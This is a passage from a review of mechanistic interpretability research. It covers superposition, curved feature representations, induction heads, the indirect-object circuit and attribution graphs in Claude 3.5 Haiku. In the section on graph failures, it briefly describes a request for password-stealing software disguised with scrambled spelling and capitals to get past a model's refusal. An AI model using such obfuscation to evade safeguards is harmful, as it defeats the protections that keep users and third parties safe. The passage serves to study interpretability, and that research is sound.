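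These results concern how many neurons are active, not what they mean, so they don't refute Cammarata's estimate that 90% of poles have one main job, which the group says it plans to test separately. But the results weaken the idea that neurons make a large model easy to read. Even if every neuron had a perfect one-line description, describing how the largest Gemma 3 model processes a single token would take about 286,000 lines.

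### Experiments that could separate the two explanations

Superposition and recursive generalization can both produce a neuron that responds to cats and cars. To tell them apart, researchers need a case in which the two lead to different results. Features that often occur together may provide one, because superposition causes little error only when the features that share neurons rarely occur together. In the three-feature example, each reading fell from 1 to 0.5 when two features were active.

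Researchers could therefore train one copy of an image model on ordinary pictures and another on pictures that often, though not always, contain both a cat and a car, and require the second model to report both. If neuron 4e:55 responds to both because they rarely appear together, showing them together often would cause errors, and training should lead the second model to represent them separately. If the neuron responds to both because both are V-shaped, it should continue to do so, since a V remains a useful clue to either.

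Researchers could also train the same network from several random starting points. Under superposition, many pairings of concepts are almost equally good, so cats might share a neuron with cars in one network and with teapots in the next. Under recursive generalization, cats should consistently share a neuron with other pointed things.

Both experiments need a fair way to decide what counts as related. People and language models are good at finding a common theme in almost any set of pictures. One safeguard would be to mix groups of images from real neurons with groups assembled at random, and ask judges to describe each group without telling them its source. If the judges find convincing themes in the random groups almost as often as in the real ones, a high score for real neurons is weak evidence that their images are related.

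Superposition might also exist in the weak activations that Cammarata and his colleagues discount. A network could use strong activations for each neuron's main feature and combinations of weak ones for rarer features. Setting the weak ones to zero would raise the loss only slightly on average but a lot on the few inputs that contain those rarer features, so an average rise of 2.9% cannot rule this out. Researchers would have to look at which tokens the model gets wrong without the weak activations.

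### Neurons write directions too

Each MLP neuron has its own direction in the residual stream, so the choice between neurons and directions is less stark than the dispute suggests. The direction is a fixed list of numbers, which the neuron multiplies by its activation and adds to the stream when it fires. Although the neuron is a single unit inside its own layer, the rest of the network receives its output as a direction across many numbers.

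The directions that neurons write to the residual stream have to overlap. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, but its residual stream holds 1,600 numbers at each position, so at most 1,600 directions, one for every 192 neurons, can be at right angles to one another. The overlap would exist even if every neuron had exactly one meaning. Cammarata may be right about the neurons of a layer, but later layers would still have to separate overlapping signals in the stream.

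A neuron's output can be easier to interpret than the inputs that activate it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" in answers about both John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but the neuron has the same effect in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts still depended on many neurons, but most of these represented concepts related to the fact.

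*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared neurons with trained methods, as AxBench had done for sparse autoencoders. Neurons steered a model about as well as the trained methods did. They detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Both studies came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, whose researchers had done much to popularize sparse autoencoders.

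Learned dictionaries still seem to contain concepts that a list of neurons lacks. A transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, predicts an MLP layer's output from its input using a few active dictionary entries. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many of these entries correspond to single neurons, with the same input and output directions and matching activations. The remaining entries differ from one training run to the next, and they do not match the way the layer's output responds to small changes in its input. Yet they include many concepts that people can interpret and that no single neuron represents. Adding the transcoder's entries to a vocabulary of neurons would bring in those concepts, along with others that might not reappear if a transcoder were trained again on the same model.

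## Can continuous and curved representations be put into discrete symbols?

A vocabulary of neurons or dictionary entries gives each item a name and a number for how strongly it is present. This works well for the Golden Gate Bridge, which a text either mentions or doesn't, but less well for a day of the week or a position in a line of text, which have many possible values in a definite order. Several studies have found that language models represent such things on circles and other curves, which do not fit along a single direction. If models also compute with those curves, a list of separate names may not show how the computation works.

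### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that features are directions has a precise form, known as the linear representation hypothesis. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, divide it into two claims. One is that every feature lies along a single line. The other is that a model's activations are a sum of a few such features:

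x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

Here x is the list of activations, each v is the fixed direction of one feature, and each f is a number giving that feature's strength. On any given input, most strengths are zero.

The linear representation hypothesis allows for continuous quantities. A model could represent temperature as a position along one direction, with warmer weather further along. The hypothesis's first claim, that each feature is one-dimensional, fails only if a feature needs two or more numbers that can't be treated separately. Engels and colleagues dispute this one-dimensional claim. They still treat a representation as a sum of features, but let each feature occupy a small space of several dimensions.

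A pair of numbers may represent two separate features rather than one two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting the axes splits it into parts that are statistically independent (their example is latitude and longitude) or parts that are never active together (their example is dog breeds). A feature that cannot be split in either way is irreducible.

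### Weekdays on a circle

A circle is irreducible in this sense. Suppose a model places the seven days of the week at equal distances around a circle, with Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). Tuesday and Sunday have the same first number, so the second is needed to tell them apart. The two numbers also aren't independent, because if the first is 1, the second must be 0. But the circle makes some calculations easy, because moving two days later is a rotation of two-sevenths of a turn from any starting day.

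Engels and colleagues searched for such features by grouping sparse autoencoder entries with similar directions. They found circles for days and months in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and one for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. They then asked models 49 questions such as what day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly, Llama 3 8B answered 29, and GPT-2 answered 8, about what guessing would achieve. A model can therefore contain a circle without being able to calculate with it.

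To test whether the two larger models used their circles, the researchers moved the starting day to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of that token's activations to their average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing all the activations with those from a question about the other day. There is less evidence for circles in general, because the search found few other multi-dimensional features that the researchers could interpret.

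### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent whole numbers with a straight line and four circles. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a spring, so they call this structure a generalized helix. They describe the activations for a number a as a weighted sum of nine quantities: a itself, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each T is the period of one circle, the amount a must increase to go once around it.

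The circle with period 10 tracks the last digit, and the one with period 2 tracks whether the number is odd. To add two numbers, a model can add their positions on each circle and drop any full turns, as the small network for modular addition does. The table shows this for 37 + 25.

| Period | Position of 37 | Position of 25 | Sum, without full turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 5 | 2/5 | 0 | 2/5 |
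| 10 | 7/10 | 5/10 | 2/10 |
| 100 | 37/100 | 25/100 | 62/100 |

The last column gives the positions of 62. The circle with period 100 on its own could in principle identify the answer, but 62 and 63 are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, compared with 36 degrees on the circle with period 10.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the formula by giving the model a prompt with the wrong first number, replacing that number's activations with those the formula predicts for the right one, and measuring how much the score of the right answer rose. It rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used the real activations for the right number. A standard summary of the same size, which keeps the nine directions in which the activations vary most, raised it by 6.13. On some other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, the formula did worse than that summary, so these models represent more about numbers than the helix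 captures.

In one of the models, GPT-J, the researchers traced which layers bring the two numbers together, which build the helix for the sum, and which turn that helix into an answer. They could not identify how the middle layers combine two helices into one. They expect the model to use trigonometric identities, but have not shown that it does.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku knows when a line is full

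Source code, old e-mails and court rulings often have lines of a fixed width, so a model that predicts such text has to predict the line breaks. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these breaks. (A manifold is a smooth shape, such as a curve or a surface.) One difficulty is that the model receives tokens with no indication of how many characters each contains.

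In their main example, lines hold up to 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. Including the space before it, "tin" would bring the line to 46 characters and "aluminum" would bring it to 51. The model should therefore write "tin" on the same line but start a new line before "aluminum". It does so in four steps:

1. **It counts the characters.** Attention heads in the first layer make rough estimates from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters per token, and correct for unusually long or short ones. Each head's output varies along something close to a straight line, but together the outputs form a curve. Heads in the next layer sharpen the estimate.
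2. **It holds the count on a curve.** The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 trace a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. The model represents the width of earlier lines on a similar curve.
3. **It compares the two.** Certain attention heads rotate one curve against the other, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. These heads respond strongly when the line is nearly full.
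4. **It decides whether the next word fits.** The model represents the space left and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions. On a graph with one quantity on each axis, a straight line separates the words that fit from those that don't.

The third step shows why the curve is useful. An attention head scores a pair of positions by multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the products. If the count and the width were single numbers, the head could only multiply them, and 42 × 50 and 30 × 70 both equal 2,100, although the first line has 8 characters left and the second has 40. Suppose instead that each character is worth 2 degrees on a circle. A count of 42 is then at 84 degrees and a width of 50 is at 100 degrees, so rotating the count by 16 degrees lines them up. The same rotation lines up a count of 92 with a width of 100. The head's score is

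cos(2° × (width − count − 8)),

which is highest when exactly 8 characters are left, whatever the width. The model's real curve is more complicated than a circle, but Gurnee and colleagues found the same effect. Before the rotation, matching points on the two curves had a similarity of at most about 0.25, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. After it, the similarity was close to 1.

The model uses several such heads with different rotations, and their combined output distinguishes all the distances that matter. One head would not be enough, because the one examined most closely gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters left.

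Interventions support this account. Deleting the six dimensions that hold the count greatly increased the model's errors where the next token was a line break, but had little effect elsewhere. Replacing the count with the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line. The researchers also used their account to find inputs that disrupt the mechanism. In files that record changes to code, the characters "@@" can mark a new place to start counting. Inserting them into ordinary text drew the counting heads' attention away from the last line break, and the model no longer predicted the break correctly.

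A simpler analysis would have missed the curve, because a linear formula applied to the activations predicts the character count very well, accounting for 98.5% of its variation. The count therefore satisfies a weaker version of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds only that a linear formula can read features out of a model's activations. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, defends this version in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, but it reveals little about how the model uses the count. In the discussion of *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter warns that a vague enough definition of "feature" can protect the hypothesis from almost any counterexample.

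### Covering a curve with dictionary entries

Gurnee and colleagues first noticed the character count through a sparse dictionary, where ten entries respond to it. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. At 50 characters both are active, and their relative strengths indicate where the count falls between them. Together, the ten entries reproduce the curve closely, with slight kinks.

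Covering a curve with overlapping entries in this way is called tiling. In the Goodfire study *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) contrast tiling with capture, in which one small, fixed group of entries reproduces the whole curve. A circle lies in a plane, for example, so a few entries that span the plane would be enough. The researchers trained dictionaries of five designs on Llama 3.1 8B and found that none captured curves compactly. The dictionaries spread each curve over many partly redundant entries, which they call dilution. On the curve for calendar years, some entries responded to the last digit of the year and others to the decade.

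A list of these entries omits several things, the first being which entries are neighbours. Engels and colleagues had found the weekdays by comparing the entries' directions, but Bhalla and colleagues could not reliably group the entries for colours, days and temperatures that way. They had more success with statistics on which entries tend to be active together or to exclude each other.

The list also makes the computation look more complicated than it is. If ten entries cover the count and ten cover the width, describing how they interact can take a hundred numbers, when one rotation would be enough. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax". They do not think the list is false, and they doubt they would have found the curve without it.

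Finally, the list is a poor guide to changing the model's behaviour. Strengthening one entry can push the activations off the curve, to a point that represents nothing. Balsam gives the example of moving in a straight line from Monday to Friday. On the circle described earlier, the halfway point is (0.05, −0.22), which is near the centre and represents no day.

Tiling may also explain why different dictionaries for the same model disagree, since there are many equally good ways to divide a curve into stretches.

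### Are the places between weekdays meaningful?

A smooth curve drawn through a model's activations for the seven weekdays does not show that the model uses the points in between. Engels and colleagues thought it might use them, because "very early on Monday" moved the activations slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved them towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring* and concluded that the weekdays behave more like seven separate states.

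Moving the activations around the circle at a steady rate in an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B hardly changed the model's output near each day but changed it quickly between days. The change was smoother in a late layer, but that layer is so close to the output that a mixture of two days can turn almost directly into a mixture of predictions.

The model also represented the time of day mostly outside the circle. Clock times shifted the activations around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. When the model had to predict the hour of a train, moving the activations halfway to the next day changed its prediction by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change in a different direction, which tracked early and late, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

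Seven names and their order around the circle may therefore be an adequate vocabulary for weekdays. Weekdays are discrete to begin with, so the result may not extend to colour or temperature, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts for later work. They also note that a circle can exist without the model using it, citing Feucht and colleagues (2026) on how Llama reasons about cyclic concepts. In Goodfire's *Neural Geometry* series, Feucht and colleagues describe a general-purpose addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that works on circular representations of numbers. If the model uses that module to answer calendar questions, the circle of weekdays may matter less to the calculation than it first appeared.

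### Do symbols lose the geometry?

A symbolic account that only lists labels leaves out the geometry the network uses to compute. "Between 35 and 55 characters" and "between 45 and 65 characters" accurately describe two entries, but nobody could work out from them that a head compares counts by rotation. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that interpretability should take geometric objects as its basic units instead of single directions.

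The other conclusion, which seems right, is that an equation is also a symbolic description. A symbol is discrete, but the quantity it stands for can vary continuously, as a salary does. In the formula for the head's score, "width" and "count" are named variables, and the cosine is a rule for combining them. The formula keeps the geometry and is much shorter than a table of interactions between entries. After finding one head that rotates the curves, Gurnee and colleagues also used the geometric account to predict, correctly, that there would be others. So only a vocabulary made entirely of discrete labels fails in these cases.

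But an equation explains little unless its symbols stand for something a reader can understand, such as a count of characters. In Smolensky's case of the simulated network, they stand only for weights and activations. The equation must also be accurate. "Break the line if the next word is longer than the space left" is a good summary of the task, but it omits that the model's early estimate of the count is typically off by about five characters and that "@@" would disrupt the count.

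The biggest obstacle is knowing which quantities to name. Everyone knows what a character count or a whole number is, but Gurnee and colleagues warn that their approach becomes difficult for concepts without such an obvious scale. Goodfire gives the example of a tree, which can vary in species, leaf colour and whether it has leaves at all. No one has a complete list of the ways trees vary, or an equation for them. By grouping entries, Bhalla and colleagues found one structure that nobody had specified beforehand, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. They regard the method as a workaround, because many entries respond to more than one thing, which makes the groups less distinct.

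## How much of a large language model's computation has been traced?

Neurons, dictionary entries and curves could supply the vocabulary of a translation, but a translation also needs rules for how these items affect one another. Researchers look for such rules in language models by tracing circuits, which are sets of connected parts that together carry out one task, such as repeating a phrase or choosing a rhyme. They have traced circuits in models ranging from two-layer toy models to a commercial product, and their accounts are less complete for larger models.

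### What the weights of an attention head reveal

Researchers can work out much of what attention heads do from their weights alone. The standard method comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a study of small transformers with attention layers but no MLPs.

An attention head has two separable jobs. It determines which earlier positions to draw on, and it determines what to copy from them. If xᵢ is the list of numbers at the current position and xⱼ is the list at an earlier one, then

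score of position j = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ

contribution of position j = (share of attention on j) × W_OV xⱼ.

In an attention head, the matrix W_QK (for "query" and "key") compares the current position with an earlier one, and the head turns the scores into shares of attention. The matrix W_OV (for "output" and "value") converts the earlier position's numbers into what the head adds at the current one. If a researcher records the shares and holds them fixed, the rest of the head is linear, so the effect of several positions is the sum of their separate effects.

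Tables of tokens can describe nearly all the computation in a model with one attention layer and nothing else. Part of the model amounts to a table of which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each attention head adds a table of triples, made up of an earlier token, the current token and a possible next token, such as "keep", "in" and "mind" in the phrase "keep it in mind".

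The factoring also explains a strange error. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also favour "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the next token plays no part in W_QK and the current token plays no part in W_OV. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights, though they would look random to someone who saw only the model's outputs.

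They also estimated that 10 of the 12 heads in one such model mainly copied, raising the probability of whatever token they attended to. They considered the summary statistic behind this estimate imperfect, but it agreed with their inspection of the weights.

Elhage and colleagues' account is faithful and nearly complete, but it is not brief, because even a model this simple is hard to describe briefly. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the full table of what one head copies has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the model's algorithm is not mysterious, but that the model contains far too much for anyone to keep in mind.

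### An induction head at work

In a model with two attention layers, heads in the second layer can use the output of heads in the first. The main result in small models is the induction head, which works like the list-copying program that Huang and colleagues recovered.

In the sequence "red blue green red", a good guess for the next word is "blue", because "blue" followed the earlier "red". A single attention layer has no general way to find it. A head can match the current "red" with the earlier one, but nothing at the position of "blue" records that "red" came before it. Two layers can find it, because a previous-token head in the first layer labels each position with the token before it. An induction head in the second layer then attends to the position whose label matches the current "red" and copies the token there, "blue".

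The table gives the comparison some illustrative numbers, with a score of 5 for a match and 0 otherwise.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 (current) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | red | blue | green | red |
| Label added in the first layer | none | red | blue | green |
| Score | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of attention | 0.7% | 98% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

To get the shares, raise e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divide each result by the sum of the results. Before dividing, the score of 5 gives about 148, and each of the others gives 1.

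If this account is right, the mechanism should work on any repeated sequence, even a meaningless one. Elhage and colleagues gave the model random tokens repeated three times, and the induction heads attended to the predicted positions. They also examined the weights and found that, in every induction head, W_QK acted to match labels and W_OV acted to copy. The evidence is unusually strong because a test on inputs unlike ordinary text and an examination of the weights both support the same short description.

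Large models contain many induction heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) argues that these heads may account for much of a model's ability to pick up patterns from its prompt. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes how the heads appear suddenly during training, as the model's errors drop sharply.

However, attention is the smaller part of an ordinary transformer, since MLP layers hold about two-thirds of the parameters. Many attention heads also interact with those layers, so Elhage and colleagues expected their method to explain less than a third of the parameters.

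### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced a grammatical task through GPT-2 small, an ordinary language model with 12 layers and 144 attention heads. The task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". The model gives the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A person could do the task by listing the names, crossing out any that occur twice, and writing down the one that remains.

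Wang and colleagues traced how the model does this by working backwards from the output, using a method they called path patching. They ran the model on a sentence about Mary and John, but replaced the signal from one head to a chosen destination with the signal from a matching sentence that had three unrelated names. If the lead of "Mary" over "John" fell sharply, that connection mattered. They then looked for the heads that fed into the ones they had found, and arrived at a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes.

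| Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position |
| Previous-token and induction heads | Pass on the same information by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | Bring that information to the end of the sentence and turn attention away from "John" |
| Name-mover heads | Attend to the remaining name and raise its score |
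| Negative name-mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name-mover heads | Raise the right name's score if the regular name movers are missing |

The model's computation closely matches the three-step method. The model also passes on a kind of pointer, since the position of the first "John" had more effect than the name itself. But it also has heads that push against the right answer, which a person writing a program for this task would have no reason to include. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, which would limit the loss when it is wrong.

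#### Why 87% was not enough

The full model's raw score for the right name, before conversion to a probability, was on average 3.56 higher than its score for the wrong name. When Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside the circuit with its average output, this gap fell by 0.46, so the circuit alone preserved 87% of it.

A circuit can score well on this test and still omit much of the mechanism. Suppose a model has two identical circuits for one task and succeeds if either works. A researcher who finds one of them can reproduce the model's performance perfectly without knowing that the other exists. The researcher would discover the omission only by deleting the known circuit and seeing that the model still performs the task equally well.

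When Wang and colleagues removed all the name-mover heads from GPT-2 small, the lead fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. They therefore proposed a stricter test of completeness: removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model should have the same effect on both. Random choices of heads gave small differences, but when they searched for the worst choices, they found sets for which the two leads differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original lead. So the circuit is missing something important. The sets of heads that revealed this mostly had no obvious meaning.

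A simpler circuit that left out two of the seven classes of heads, the backup and negative heads, came closer to the full model, with a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.46. Ranking circuits by faithfulness alone would therefore favor the less complete one.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to design inputs that should cause errors. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should lead to more mistakes. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Mentioning John again instead reduced the error rate to 0.4%. These results matched the prediction, though the researchers admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

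The MLP layers remained unexplained. Removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of those later layers together left the model unable to do the task.

### How large is a circuit?

Later studies showed that a score like 87% depends on how researchers choose to test the circuit, as well as on the circuit itself. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by removing whole heads. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) also tested the connections and found that the circuit's score was highly sensitive to such choices.

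The score can exceed 100%, so it is not a percentage in the usual sense. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) traced how models read sentences that are ambiguous partway through. One circuit scored 3.48, meaning it favoured one continuation more than three times as strongly as the full model did. This can happen when a circuit leaves out parts that weaken the preference, as the negative name movers do. Another circuit scored only 0.07. Interventions on the interpretable features still reversed the models' behaviour, while random interventions did not, so researchers can find parts that matter while missing most of the mechanism.

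The size of a circuit also depends on the minimum score a researcher accepts. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) counted the connections needed for the indirect-object task in two models. One was trained normally and the other adversarially, with inputs designed to cause errors.

| Target score | Connections, ordinary training | Connections, adversarial training |
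|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The last ten percentage points took 15,000 more connections in the ordinary model. A small circuit that scores well may therefore be the easy part of a much larger mechanism. The adversarially trained model needed far fewer additional connections, so the task itself does not require that many.

Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, looked at a model's whole output instead of one task. They searched for the subgraph of a given size that best approximates the output, and found that a small one, mostly in the early layers, can reproduce the head of the distribution (the most probable tokens). Tracing a model's most likely next word therefore seems more feasible. But the method only finds which parts are sufficient, and researchers still have to work out what those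 parts do.

### Building an attribution graph

Researchers did a great deal of work to trace the indirect-object circuit, which covers a single task, and the attention heads they found can do other things in other tasks. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a method from Anthropic that starts from a single prompt and traces parts smaller than heads. One of its examples is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG".

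The method first replaces the model's MLP neurons with features learned by a cross-layer transcoder, a variant of the transcoders described earlier. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical token.

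Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs gives a *replacement model*. In an 18-layer research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which made it harder by excluding obvious continuations. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku reproduced its model less accurately, with an error of 21.7% compared with 11.5% for the smaller model.

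The replacement gives a different output from the original model half the time, so it can't reliably explain any particular answer. The researchers therefore correct it for the prompt they are studying. They add *error nodes*, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, and fix the attention patterns at their values in the original model. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This match is not evidence that the features are right, because even if the transcoder were useless, the error nodes would supply everything needed to produce it.

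The researchers can now draw the graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible outputs. Each connection's strength is the activation of the feature it starts from multiplied by a weight. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the input to any feature is the sum of the strengths of its incoming connections. Suppose a feature that promotes "DAG" receives 3 from features for "Digital", 2 from features for "Analytics" and 1 from an error node. Its total input is 6, and the sixth that comes from the error node is unexplained.

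Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, so the researchers prune nodes that have little influence on the output. They measure the resulting loss with a completeness score, roughly the share of the input to important nodes that comes from known sources rather than errors. Anything they prune counts as an error. The scores for one acronym were as follows.

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
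|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Making a graph smaller makes it less complete, and one with 27 nodes is missing over 40% of the relevant input.

Finally, a person groups features with similar roles into "supernodes", such as all the features that respond to the word "digital", and labels them. The resulting graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers change features in the original and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

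### Planning a rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was the first line of a rhyming couplet about someone who saw a carrot "and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The graph suggested that the model, although it predicts one token at a time, represented possible rhymes before the second line began, rather than only near the end. On the line break, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then contributed to the final word. They also contributed to the word "like" in the middle of the line, by activating features that precede comparisons.

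Lindsey and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit".
- When they suppressed both words and added a feature for "green", the likely ending changed only if they did so at the line break. The same change at other tokens had no effect.
- In a random sample of 25 poems, they added features for "rabbit" or "green". The model ended the line with the added word in 70% of cases, usually with a sentence that suited it.

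"Choose a rhyming word, then write a line that leads to it" is therefore a good short description of how the model wrote this couplet, but it leaves out how the model builds a grammatical line around the rhyming word. It also may not apply to every poem, because Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed the features in the others, or the model may not always plan.

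Most of the graphs contain several routes to the same answer. When the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped to produce "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with ones for California changed the answer to "Sacramento", so the model was using the intermediate step. But the graph also contained a direct route from Dallas to Austin, as if the model had partly memorized the pair. Describing the computation only as two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, would leave out this direct route.

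### When the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The estimate is rough and depends on their own judgment of what counts as satisfying. They add that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Many failures result from holding the attention patterns fixed. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph correctly traces this to the earlier "Sally" but cannot explain the interesting part, which is why any head attended to it. The older account of induction heads does explain that. A graph for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended has the same problem. It shows the model copying the letter B from beside the right answer, but not how the model identified 1945 as right.

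Error nodes also prevented the researchers from tracing a model's refusal back to the prompt. The prompt disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error node. Unusual inputs are common in misuse, so this is a serious weakness for anyone who hopes to use graphs to investigate it.

The graphs also show only active features, although inactive ones can matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote saying it can't answer. They are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. To explain a confident wrong answer about an unfamiliar person, a researcher has to find out why those features, which the ordinary graph omits, were inactive.

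In other cases the features are narrower than the concept a reader is looking for. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. A person can group the narrower features under one label, but the label then describes the person's grouping as well as the model.

More seriously, the replacement model may reach the right activations by the wrong steps. In one graph that used a separate transcoder for each layer, features for Copenhagen and Denmark activated each other repeatedly from layer to layer. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed this sequence into a single early step. This made the graph easier to read, but less faithful if the original model also goes through the repeated steps.

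Ameisen and colleagues measured this problem by making the same changes to the corrected replacement and to the original. One layer later, the directions of the effects had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. The effects diverged more with each layer, especially in size. The influence a graph predicted between two features had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier one, which is good enough for choosing experiments but not for replacing them.

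The experiments in the case studies are also fairly coarse. The researchers usually changed several features at once and chose the layers where the change had the largest effect. The results are therefore better evidence for a graph's main arrows than for the exact strengths of those arrows.

### Tracing after the first graphs

Anthropic, which developed the method, released its tools publicly, and *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting software library, which works with openly available models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and other groups replicated and extended the work in a joint report on the website Neuronpedia. The public tools and the replication matter for the evidence because outsiders cannot inspect the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

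Two of the 2026 studies discussed earlier address particular weaknesses of the first graphs. The study of line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku explains the attention step that compares the character count with the line's width. But this explanation required close study of a single behaviour, and the work did not produce a general way of adding attention to graphs.

The other study, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, avoids transcoder errors by tracing circuits through a model's own neurons. Its result is surprising because Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons much worse than transcoder features on all their measures. The disagreement may be partly due to how the two groups selected neurons. Ameisen and colleagues set every neuron below a fixed threshold to zero, whereas Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons that mattered to a task. Someone still has to interpret the parts of a neuron circuit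 and the connections between them.

### Splitting the weights into parts

Researchers build attribution graphs by dividing a model's activations into parts and then working out how the parts interact. Others divide up the weights instead, reasoning that the weights are what the model has learned and carry out each step of its computation.

The earlier example of three features stored in two neurons shows what such a division looks like. Its weights were

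W = [[1, −0.5, −0.5], [0, 0.87, −0.87]],

where each inner pair of brackets is a row and each column is one feature's direction. There are many ways to write W as a sum of simpler matrices. One is to use a separate matrix for each neuron, keeping one row and setting the other to zero. Another is to use a separate matrix for each feature, keeping one column at a time. Both sums return W exactly.

The split by neuron and the split by feature differ in how many parts they need for a given input. If only feature 2 is active, the activations should be (−0.5, 0.87). Producing them takes both parts of the split by neuron but only one part of the split by feature, and a researcher could delete the other two feature parts without changing the result. When features are rarely active, the split by feature gives a much shorter account of each input, even though it has more parts in total.

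In January 2025, Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues published attribution-based parameter decomposition, a method that searches for such splits automatically. It looks for simple parts that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed for any one input. The method estimates how strongly each part affects the output to decide which ones are needed. It recovered the expected parts in small networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew, including one with superposition. But it required a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings.

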